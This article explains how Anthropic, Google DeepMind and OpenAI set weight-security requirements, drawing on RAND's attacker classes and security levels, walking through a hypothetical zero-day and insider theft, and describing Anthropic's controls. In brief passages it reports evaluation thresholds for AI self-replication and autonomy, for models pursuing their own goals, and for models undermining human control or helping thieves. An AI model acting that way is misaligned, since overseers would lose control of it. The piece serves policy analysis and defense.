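# Which attackers frontier AI developers' safety frameworks require weight security to stop

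## Model weights, attackers and security levels

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of advanced AI models sets out which dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and what precautions it takes once a model has them. One precaution is security against theft, above all theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which make up the model itself. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, three of the leading developers, all publish such frameworks. No company can stop every thief, so each has had to decide, openly or by leaving the matter vague, which ones its security must stop. Possible attackers include lone hackers, criminal gangs, rival companies, the developer's own employees and the intelligence services of major states.

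### What a thief gets

A large language model is stored as a very big file of numbers, called weights. Producing the file is the expensive part. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the American research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Thieves who copy the file avoid those costs but still need computers to run the model. The report estimates that running it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Thieves also need the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, and they may be able to work that out from the weights.

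The developer also loses control over how the copy is used. A company that offers a model over the internet trains it to refuse certain requests, and surrounds it with filters, logs and staff who close the accounts of abusers. Someone who runs a copy elsewhere avoids the filters and the staff. The copy still has its trained refusals, but whoever holds the weights can remove them with further training. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) justifies weight security on the grounds that someone who obtains the weights may be able to remove any safeguard and use whatever dangerous abilities the model has.

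Security specialists call the unauthorized copying of weights out of a developer's systems exfiltration. The developer cannot take the copy back. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

Weights are easier to guard than most of a developer's secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and many colleagues need to know it to do their jobs. Weights run to terabytes, which makes a copy in transit easier to notice, and most staff can use a model without reading the whole file. But customers want the model available at all hours, so the developer cannot keep the weights offline. Once a company publishes a model's weights, as some do, securing them no longer serves a purpose.

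### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR, a research organization that helped invent the idea, compares twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California has since passed a law, Senate Bill 53, that requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it.

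Most frameworks start from a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must take further measures. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. In the wording METR reproduces, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry when it can meaningfully help people with only a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must compare that help with what the same people could have done using the tools available in 2021. This extra ability to cause harm is called uplift.

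Crossing a capability threshold triggers safeguards. Some are meant to prevent customers from misusing the model through the developer's own service, while weight security is meant to prevent theft of the model itself. Eleven of the twelve companies METR reviewed include weight security in their policies, and nine define capability thresholds.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group first reviews a report on what the model can do. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a second report on how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each possibility, and the remaining risk. The group may recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on whether to go ahead. OpenAI therefore judges its own work at every stage, though it may bring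 in outside testers.

That decision binds a company more firmly under some policies than others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, arguing that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them.

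### Why the requirement needs an attacker

A threshold sets when a company should improve its security, but not by how much. A requirement for "strong security" is too vague to test. If the company specifies an attacker's head count, budget and deadline, it can hire a team of about that strength and see whether the team gets in. Nuclear regulators have taken this approach for decades. They write a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers that a site's defenses must be able to defeat.

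RAND (2024) notes that general security frameworks, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, have moved away from fixed levels and let each organization define its own requirements. It argues that this is reasonable when an organization mainly risks its own money, but less so for dangerous models. Companies can reach very different conclusions about what robust security requires, and the public bears much of the harm if a company gets it wrong.

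### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND developed a common scale after interviewing 32 experts, including six national-security officials and eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies. The scale sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the security a system needs against attacks in the class with the same number.

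| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority or untargeted attacks | SL2 |
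| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Leading criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
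| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on the handful of operations they care about most | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, so the same attacker can appear in more than one row. A skilled hacker group that attacks targets at random counts as OC2, and the same group may count as OC3 when it has a chosen target and several months to work. "State attackers" covers both OC4 and OC5. Nevo and colleagues think the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while even those nations rarely attempt OC5 operations. A company that declares states out of scope therefore excludes fairly routine operations as well as rare ones.

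The budgets also understate an attacker's resources, because they cover a single operation and exclude whatever the attacker already owns. A state agency may have spent decades building access that costs it little to reuse. For this reason, RAND warns against estimating danger from the full price of an attack.

### A theft, step by step

A crew of ten trying to steal a new model's weights might study the developer for some weeks and learn that its engineers log in from home through a particular remote-access program. One of the crew might then find a flaw in the program that its maker doesn't know about. Such a flaw is called a zero-day because the maker has had zero days to repair it, so even a diligent company has no update to install.

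The flaw gets the attackers only as far as one engineer's laptop. There they steal a login and use it to enter a software-testing server, where they find a forgotten account with permission to read the model weights. Every step depends on how this company has arranged its systems, so the attackers could not have bought the sequence ready-made. It is a novel attack chain, a series of intrusion steps devised for a single target, often including zero-days.

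Now suppose the crew has a friend who is an insider, a researcher at the company who opens the weights as part of her job. She needs neither the flaw nor the chain, but she has to get several terabytes out of the company without anyone noticing.

Nevo and colleagues asked their experts to estimate the chance that each of 38 attack methods would succeed, in bands of 20 percentage points. For finding and exploiting a single zero-day, the experts put the chance at 20 to 40 percent for an OC2 attacker, 60 to 80 percent for OC3 and more than 80 percent for the two state classes. For having a ready supply of zero-days, they put it at 20 to 40 percent for OC3 and 60 to 80 percent for OC4. Using one zero-day therefore does not mark an attacker as a state, though having a ready supply is stronger evidence.

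These scores are rough averages of opinion from 2024, and they assume an ordinary technology company with basic defenses, not a frontier developer. "Success" means only that the method brings the attacker closer to the weights. However, each score is for one attempt by one attacker. If a method works one time in five and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 89 percent.

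Many real break-ins don't require such sophisticated methods. The breach of the password manager LastPass, one of the cases RAND collects, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had released a patch more than two years earlier.

### Where the insiders go

RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside crime syndicates, although a disgruntled researcher relies on access and has nothing like a million dollars or ten professional hackers. Nevo and colleagues group the two because robust defenses against them cost about the same, but they acknowledge that the measures only partly overlap. SL3 therefore includes everything needed for both.

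SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Protection against employees is therefore part of what SL3 adds. OC3 includes both insiders and professional gangs, but the measures against them differ, so a company could monitor its staff closely and add little to its SL2 defenses against gangs, or the reverse.

The scale has no row for an employee who works for a foreign government. It treats bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates as methods of attack. Experts put the chance that a bribe would work at 60 to 80 percent for both a crime syndicate and an OC4 operation. They gave planting a candidate the lowest score for every class up to OC3, 40 to 60 percent for OC4 and over 80 percent for OC5. An insider sent by a state therefore fits better in the state's row than with the disgruntled employees, although RAND's label for OC3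 uses the general term "insider threats".

### Goals and benchmarks

Each security level on RAND's scale has a goal and a benchmark, and much of the confusion about the scale comes from treating them as the same thing. The goal is an outcome, which for SL3 is that the system can likely thwart OC3 attackers. The benchmark is a sample list of measures that the experts judge to be roughly the minimum for reaching the goal.

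RAND built the lists mainly by matching defenses to attack methods. A defense against a method goes into the lowest level whose attacker class has more than a 20 percent chance of succeeding with it. An armed break-in gets the lowest score for OC1 to OC3 and a higher one for OC4, so by this rule the defenses against it start at SL4. The experts then adjusted the lists by hand, partly to add redundancy.

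SL2 requires a company to keep weights only on servers and to log sensitive access. SL3 adds a restricted software interface that all authorized users must use, approval by more than one person for sensitive actions, an insider-threat program and two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers, with the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would take help from the national-security community.

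The goals are worded less confidently at the higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, whereas an SL5 system is one that somebody "could plausibly" claim thwarts most top-priority state operations. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

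RAND says the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Google quotes that line in a footnote and adopts RAND's goals but not its measures. This is a legitimate way to use the scale, and it lets the company protect itself in ways RAND did not think of. It also means that "security level 3" in a company's framework is an aim, and readers cannot use RAND's list to find out what the company has installed.

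The three companies use RAND's scale to different degrees. Google recommends levels 3 and 4 for models that speed up or automate AI research. For other dangerous abilities, it recommends its own "security level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* mentions SL4 only in its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company's existing ASL-3 Security Standard has its own list of attackers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) ties the company's security program to the general business standards ISO 27001 (an international standard for managing information security) and SOC 2 (a type of outside audit).

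## Anthropic's ASL-3 standard: stop the attackers whom the model would make more dangerous

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sorts precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level combines measures against misuse by users with measures against theft. ASL-2, which applied to all of Anthropic's models until May 2025, required security that would stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 was meant mainly for models that could significantly help people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction, and it required security against a longer list of attackers. The ASL scale is separate from RAND's similarly numbered one. Anthropic drew up its own list of attackers, on the principle that security should stop the people whom a stolen model would make more dangerous.

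### The 2023 promise about states

In the first version of the policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to hardening its security at ASL-3 so that non-state attackers would probably fail to steal the weights, and states and other advanced attackers could not steal them "without significant expense." In an appendix, Anthropic restated the part about states as "some defense."

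Anthropic put no figure on the expense. On RAND's scale, published the following year, the top class of state operation has a hundred times the budget of the class below, so a cost that would deter a small intelligence service might not deter a large one. Almost any serious security program could have met the promise, and an outsider would have struggled to show that Anthropic had broken it.

The policy already contained an early form of the later exclusions. Anthropic expected AI models to raise the risk of catastrophe first through non-state attackers. A footnote defined these as hacker groups, terrorists and industrial spies, whether persistent or opportunistic, but excluded "a small number (~10)" of non-state actors with state-level resources or backing. Anthropic left it to higher safety levels to keep models from adding to the destructive power of those actors and of states.

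Version 1.0 also committed Anthropic to having staff reach the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, and to running only approved software on its computers. A dedicated team with access to the company's designs and code would test its defenses, including those against insiders. Anthropic based these commitments on a draft of RAND's report. It promised that once RAND published the report, it would provide a fuller list of the measures it had put in place.

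### The lists of October 2024

In version 2.0, which took effect on October 15, 2024, Anthropic dropped the sentence about expense and adopted a new goal, to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." Two lists explained what "most" meant. Anthropic kept both lists word for word in versions 2.1 (March 31, 2025) and 2.2 (May 14, 2025), except for a footnote about employees.

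In version 2.2, Anthropic counted these groups as in scope:

- hacktivists, who break into computer systems for political ends
- criminal hacker groups
- organized cybercrime groups
- terrorist organizations
- corporate espionage teams
- internal employees, though from May 2025 the footnote left out those with access to the systems that process model weights
- state-sponsored programs that use broad, untargeted techniques and no novel attack chains

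It counted these as out of scope:

- state-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example through novel attack chains or by compromising an insider
- about ten non-state actors that have state-level resources or backing and can develop novel attack chains using zero-days

Anthropic's changelog describes the lists as clarifying which attackers were in and out of scope. That is a fair description for criminals and terrorists, but the commitment on states changed.

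| Attacker | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals, terrorists, industrial spies | Unlikely to be able to steal the weights | Anthropic "highly protected" |
| States using broad, untargeted techniques | Could not steal them without significant expense | Anthropic "highly protected" |
| States targeting Anthropic | Could not steal them without significant expense | Out of scope |
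| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | Not counted among non-state attackers; perhaps covered by the promise about expense | Out of scope |

Anthropic thus promised more protection against a state's routine, indiscriminate hacking but none against a state that specifically targeted the company. The practical loss was probably small, because nobody could have tested the old promise and defenses that hold off a well-funded criminal group also make a state's attack harder.

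### The argument for leaving states out

Anthropic's stated reason was that further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm." The reasoning behind this comes from other parts of the policy.

ASL-3 security applies to a model that reaches the CBRN-3 capability threshold (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Such a model can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. To test for this, Anthropic compares what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes that they have funding and up to a year, but no specialized expertise at the start. Such a model is dangerous because many more people could cause kinds of damage that they couldn't before.

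A stolen copy would be useful to such people. Making one of these weapons takes a long time and often fails, and Anthropic's advisers thought a model would contribute mostly by helping repeatedly over a long period. Anyone running a private copy could keep asking it for help for months, and the developer could not stop them.

A government weapons program, by contrast, already employs experts. Stealing a model that can turn a science graduate into a passable weapons maker would therefore add little to the harm that government can do. Defending against the government would also cost far more than defending against criminals. Anthropic wanted its strictest safeguards to apply to the models that pose the most risk.

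Some models might be good enough to help the experts too, so the policy includes a second test. While Anthropic upgrades a model to ASL-3, it must also run a follow-up assessment to check that the model is still well short of the next thresholds. For weapons, the next threshold is CBRN-4, which a model reaches if it could substantially boost a moderately resourced state program with its own expert team. Anthropic defined this as lifting a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. If a model is well short of CBRN-4, states gain little from it and stay out of scope. Otherwise, Anthropic expected to need ASL-4.

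Anthropic therefore had to justify the exclusion of states again for each new model, and the exclusion was only as reliable as the test used to justify it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the manager in charge of the policy, made the final decision on whether a model was far enough from the threshold.

The reasoning fits states better than it fits the ten or so non-state groups. Anthropic identified those groups by their hacking skill and resources, but its reason for leaving them out concerns their skill at making weapons. A syndicate with expert hackers may employ no biologists. When it comes to biological weapons, its members would be people with basic technical backgrounds, whom a CBRN-3 model would make more dangerous. The policy contains no threshold for such a group, since CBRN-4 concerns state programs.

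Another gap is that Anthropic set no threshold for the ability to automate sophisticated cyberattacks, listing it only as something to investigate. A model could therefore pass the follow-up assessment and still be very useful to a state's hackers. The argument also depends on a state having no other harmful use for stolen weights, which critics dispute.

### Three thieves

Suppose a ransomware gang spends several months attacking Anthropic. It buys a zero-day in the program that engineers use to log in from home and works its way toward the weights. ASL-3 security must stop this gang because it is an organized cybercrime group. The phrase about novel attack chains in the in-scope list applies only to states, and using a zero-day does not take the gang out of scope. It would be out of scope only if it were one of the ten or so exempt groups, which the policy doesn't name.

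In the next example, a state's intelligence agency scans the internet for servers with a flaw that the software's maker patched a month ago, and finds one that belongs to Anthropic. ASL-3 covers this attack too, because the agency wasn't targeting Anthropic in particular and used no new methods. It is also the easiest attack to prevent, since Anthropic only has to install the patch.

Finally, the same agency decides it wants Claude, Anthropic's model, and attacks the company through a zero-day in the remote-access program. This theft is out of scope, but if the gang stole the weights through the same flaw, Anthropic's security would have fallen short of its standard. The engineers watching the intrusion might not know which attacker they were dealing with.

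Defenses work the same way whether the attacker is a state or a gang, so in practice the scope determines how strong an attack Anthropic must prepare for. Here, that is an attack with the budget and patience of a gang, not those of an intelligence agency.

An agency that targets Anthropic with old tricks, such as a fake login page that collects an engineer's password, falls between these cases. It would be targeting the company specifically, which suggests that the standard excludes it. But the policy describes "non-targeted" techniques as "not novel attack chains," and a fake login page isn't novel, which suggests the opposite. The ambiguity matters because many real break-ins rely on simple methods.

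### The thresholds that would have brought states in

In version 2.0, Anthropic had not yet worked out which abilities would require ASL-4. It did set a threshold for AI research. A model that could either fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress would need at least ASL-3 security. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard that would protect the weights from states, especially if progress accelerated dramatically.

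Version 2.1 introduced CBRN-4 and divided the research threshold in two. For models that could automate a junior researcher's work (AI R&D-4), Anthropic now required only ASL-3 security and a written case that it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. Five and a half months earlier, its policy had said that this ability would probably require security against states. Version 2.1 made protection against states a firm requirement for models that could dramatically accelerate AI development (AI R&D-5), which needed at least ASL-4 security.

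Anthropic measured the acceleration in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing power. It roughly estimated that from 2018 to early 2024, the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2 times a year, more efficient algorithms added a further factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run added a factor of 3, for a combined growth of about 35 times a year. A model would reach AI R&D-5 if two years of such progress happened, or seemed likely to happen, within one year. Two years of progress would be growth of 35 × 35, or 1,225 times, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

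Anthropic had only sketched ASL-4. In 2023 it guessed that the standard would require theft to be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors," even with help from a significant number of employees and from the model itself. It suggested rooms built to the standards of intelligence agencies and thought the work would take new research and years of planning. It also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

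Anthropic withdrew the equivalent promise in version 2.1, saying that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. It committed instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Version 2.2, which was in force until Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, still left the contents of ASL-4 to "a future update." ASL-4 would have brought states into scope, but it had only a name and a one-line aim, with no list of attackers and no measures.

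Meanwhile, Anthropic found it harder to rule out that its models had reached the thresholds. On February 10, 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but acknowledged that this judgment was becoming more subjective than the company would like.

### Objections to the 2024 rewrite

Critics of version 2.0 mostly objected to what Anthropic had taken out. Anthropic had promised to publish a fuller list of security measures after RAND released its report, but the report came out in May 2024 and the list did not follow. Version 2.0 instead replaced the 2023 controls with four general criteria, which required Anthropic to model the threats it faced, follow recognized security frameworks, plan audits, and document how partners' data centers met the same criteria. The critics saw these as themes that a company could claim to have satisfied with very different levels of security.

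Anthropic answered in the changelog that requirements based on outcomes would let it adapt its safeguards as its understanding of the risks improved. On the day the new version took effect, Anthropic also published a long list of planned controls, which it described as non-binding. The list included temporary rather than standing access to the weights, sweeps of its offices for surveillance equipment, and fake model weights as decoys.

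Some outsiders defended Anthropic, arguing that committing to particular tools too early wastes effort and that the new version was much clearer about which attackers security had to stop, which they considered more important. They had a point about the attackers, since version 1.0 had dealt with them in a phrase and a footnote. But the critics had also identified a real loss, because it is easier to find out whether a company requires two people to approve access than whether it is "highly protected."

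Critics also complained that version 2.0 made a large change to a trigger for ASL-3 with little explanation. Under version 1.0, a model also needed ASL-3 security if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic would test this with tasks such as building a fake version of its own service to steal customers' access keys, and passing half the tasks would trigger the requirement. Version 2.0 turned this trigger into a "checkpoint," at which Anthropic would do more testing and aim to be close to ASL-3 security. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that it no longer believed these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, would make ASL-3 necessary, but did not explain why.

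### ASL-3 in force: Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied the standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model needed it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to need only ASL-2 protections, but had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic decided to protect its next most advanced model at ASL-3 whether or not the tests showed a need. It wanted the protections ready before they became mandatory, and it expected to learn from running them.

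Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons tests, and some of Anthropic's outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried before. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Under its policy, Anthropic must act as though a model has crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is safely below it. Anthropic released the model while still evaluating it and kept open the option of returning to ASL-2. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, did not come near the threshold.

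The follow-up assessment mattered more for whether state attackers were covered. In it, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, which kept targeted state attacks out of scope. The activation report covers this determination in one sentence.

The report words the scope slightly differently from the policy. It includes the same criminals, terrorists, hacktivists and corporate spies, along with employees who lack access to the weights and "undifferentiated attacks from state-sponsored groups." It excludes the other insiders, "nation-state attackers" and "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors." An advanced persistent threat is a skilled group that breaks into a chosen target and stays there, often on behalf of a government. This exclusion seems broader than the policy's. It appears to cover the agency with the fake login page, and it replaces "about ten" non-state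 groups with a category of no stated size.

Anthropic planned its defenses around six routes to the weights:

- employees' laptops and phones
- software and services from suppliers
- physical break-ins and the coercion of staff
- systems hosted in the cloud
- the widening of limited access into greater access
- the removal of the data itself

It reported more than 100 new controls and described four in some detail.

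The most unusual security measure is a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are large, a low limit makes them slow to steal. A thief could copy out two terabytes of weights in about half an hour at one gigabyte per second, but would need more than two days at ten megabytes per second, which would give staff time to notice and cut the connection. In May 2025 the limits were still preliminary, but Anthropic expected them to become low enough over time that even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected.

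Another control requires two people for any access to the weights. An employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval on the spot. The permission soon expires. An attacker who takes over one person's account therefore gains much less. Anthropic also restricted company computers to approved software, which blocks simpler malicious programs, and tightened its review of changes to sensitive code, using Claude to help with the routine reviews.

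Anthropic counted targeted attacks by states as out of scope, but it was building a version of a defense that RAND associates with state attackers. RAND's benchmarks put approval by more than one person at SL3 and hardware limits on outgoing data at SL4. Anthropic saw its limits on outgoing data as a step toward keeping the weights on isolated networks, if that ever became necessary.

Anthropic acknowledged gaps in the system, writing that its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect" and that it was still working to reduce the number of exceptions to its controls. People in security and related roles made up 5.2 percent of its staff, just within the 5 to 10 percent that the policy expected.

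### Rival companies and cloud hosts

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* questioned whether Anthropic could stop corporate espionage teams, which the standard lists as in scope. Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic serves Claude from Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers, so copies of the weights sit on machines those companies control. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's own staff could walk up to the machines, alter the access logs and extract the weights.

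Such a team would not be working for a state and would not need a zero-day. Habryka thought the exemption for about ten non-state groups would not cover it either, because a list that included companies with the hacking ability of Amazon and Google would have far more than ten entries. He complained that Anthropic had promised protection it could not deliver, though he did not think a theft was likely. He put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at around 6 percent.

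Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including the cloud. The activation report also requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders. This is a reasonable answer for ordinary intruders, but it is less clear that it covers an order from the leadership of the company that owns the data center, and Clinton would not discuss particular partners.

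Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, answered that such a theft was out of scope. He read the May 2025 exclusion of certain insiders as covering people with authorized access at partner companies, but Habryka rejected that reading. Karnofsky also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their own partners.

At this level of capability, Karnofsky worried mainly about individual terrorists or small groups of them, and he thought it was enough for the standard to screen off most opportunistic attackers. Anthropic described the aim of ASL-2 in almost the same way. If he was right, the argument from added danger supports a shorter list of attackers than the one Anthropic published. A rival company that stole Claude would presumably want it for business, and a CBRN-3 model would not make that company more dangerous in the sense that the threshold measures. The policy gives no separate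 reason for including corporate spies.

Habryka thought it would be reasonable for Anthropic not to guard against its largest American competitors, as long as the policy made that clear. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the wording, and that he had come to doubt whether a policy should go into such detail. The next version was the rewrite of February 2026.

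## Google DeepMind: a recommended security level for each dangerous capability

The *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Google developed with its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, describes abilities that would make a model dangerous and recommends a security level for each. Google calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It has never published a list of attackers like Anthropic's, but since 2025 its security levels have followed RAND's scale, in which each level represents a class of attacker. Level 2 corresponds to a lone professional hacker working for several weeks, and level 4 to the ordinary operations of a capable intelligence agency.

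Anthropic applied one list of attackers to every model that needed ASL-3 security. Google's method can require security against different attackers depending on what the model can do. But readers can identify those attackers only from the number of the security level, and Google has changed scales once and then added a level that RAND never defined.

### From Google's own scale to RAND's

Google published version 1.0 of its safety framework on May 17, 2024, with five security levels. Level 0 was ordinary industry practice, such as multi-factor authentication. Level 1 limited access to the most valuable models. Level 2 stopped people outside the core research team from accessing the weights on their own authority unless the business needed it. Level 3 let the researchers who still had that access use it only from hardened workstations that logged their activity. Level 4 denied nearly all staff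 access to the weights and kept them on hardware that even well-funded attackers would find difficult to break into.

Google matched these levels roughly to those in an early RAND paper, with its level 1 at about RAND's level 3 and its level 4 at about RAND's level 5. Google had not yet decided which level each dangerous capability needed, so version 1.0 did not imply that security had to stop any particular attacker.

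In version 2.0, dated February 4, 2025, Google replaced its own security scale with RAND's and recommended a level for every Critical Capability Level that concerned misuse, a category that then included AI research. It set no security level for two further thresholds, for models that might purposefully undermine human control. It recommended RAND level 2 for weapons and cyberattacks. By the rough conversion of 2024, that was weaker than the first level above ordinary practice in version 1.0. This did not break a commitment, because Google had never assigned the old levels to any capability. Both versions use the term "level 2", but in 2024 it meant something close to RAND's level 3 or 4.

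Google also removed version 1.0's threshold for models that could significantly help experts, defined as people with a PhD or more, develop new biological threats. Since version 2.0, the weapons threshold has covered only help for people with fewer resources. Anthropic used its CBRN-4 threshold to decide when a model might help a state's weapons program and so need more security. Google has no equivalent, so a model could become useful to a state's weapons scientists without Google raising the security level it recommends for weapons capabilities.

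In version 3.0, on September 22, 2025, Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation and reduced two cyber thresholds to one. In version 3.1, on April 17, 2026, it raised its security recommendation for weapons, cyber and manipulation to a new level, 2+. It also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm, and recommended no particular security level for them.

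Version 3.1 is the latest edition listed on Google DeepMind's web page *Frontier safety*. It was still the newest on September 23, 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). A month later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed a new model against the tracked levels from version 3.1.

| Dangerous ability | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | Google's reason in 3.1 |
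|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons: helps actors with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2 | 2 | 2+ | Some of these weapons are hard to defend against, so a theft could do great damage. But the actors who would gain most are unlikely to mount a theft at RAND's OC3 level. |
| Cyber: helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add severe harm | 2 | 2 | 2+ | States may want the model. But automated defense and social adaptation would limit the damage, so higher security is probably not worth its cost to innovation. |
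| Manipulation (exploratory): can substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings | None | 2 | 2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself. |
| Accelerated AI research: has substantially sped up AI progress | 3 | 3 | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models. But the speed-up will come from models combined with workflows, so the weights alone matter less. |
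| Automated AI research: can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | 4 | 4 | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far greater capabilities, perhaps with no effective defense against them. |

Google recommends security against states only in the last row, and only against their ordinary operations. It does not recommend level 5 in any row, so it never asks developers to stop a leading state's top-priority operations.

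### Weapons: the thief and the user

Google accepts that the theft of a model useful for weapons could be highly damaging. It still recommends a low security level because it thinks the people who would gain most from using the model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to attempt a theft at the level RAND calls OC3, which includes criminal syndicates.

Anthropic's argument for leaving states out also starts from the people whom a stolen model would make more dangerous. Google also considers whether those people could steal the model. If they couldn't, Google sees no need to raise the security level because of them.

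This works as long as the thief is also the user. But a gang could steal the weights and sell copies or post them online, giving the model to people who could not have broken into Google themselves. Google lists a leak of the weights among the dangers in this row.

Another difficulty is that OC3, as RAND describes it, includes well-resourced terrorist organizations, which would probably want such a model, and insiders, who need very little money. An employee with a grudge and access to the weights, for example, is both a poorly resourced actor and an OC3 threat.

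When Google raised the level to 2+, it barely changed this reasoning, adding only that someone might tamper with the weights as well as steal them. The reasoning therefore still supports level 2 rather than 2+. Elsewhere in the document, Google says the extra measures address risks from insiders and well-resourced outsiders, but it does not explain why a model useful for weapons now needs them.

### Cyber: the cost to innovation

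Google can't say the same about cyberattacks, because it expects that well-resourced states might want the model. In version 2.0, it also expected such a model to help fairly well-resourced attackers hit government bodies and critical infrastructure at lower cost. If security should stop anyone whom a stolen model would make more dangerous, it should stop these attackers.

Google leaves out the higher security levels because it concludes that they are probably not worth slowing down the developer's own work. It reasons that a stolen model would help attackers, but that defenders could use AI to protect their systems automatically and society would adapt in other ways. Google therefore considers the overall harm from a theft uncertain, and in version 2.0 called it "relatively ambiguous."

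Security slows research, for instance when staff must wait for a second person's approval. But Google weighs this slowdown against the harm without giving an estimate of either, so nobody outside the company can check its judgment.

The point about defense is also weaker than it looks, because a theft helps only attackers. Defenders can use the developer's model whether or not anyone steals it. The harm depends on how many flaws defenders have already fixed, and they can be slow to fix them, as the LastPass breach showed.

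Google makes a similar argument about manipulation, where it thinks the harm would come slowly enough for people to learn to resist. For fully automated AI research, however, it recommends level 4 even though it expects "substantial innovation costs."

The recommended security level for cyber is tied to the Critical Capability Level, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had not yet reached. According to ConductAtlas, a site that archives technology companies' documents, Google reported that the model had reached only the alert threshold for cyber. This threshold is slightly below the Critical Capability Level, and when a model crosses it, Google analyzes the risk and prepares a response plan. Google DeepMind (2025) said that it also applies security measures before a model reaches the Critical Capability Level, as part of normal development.

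### What the plus sign adds

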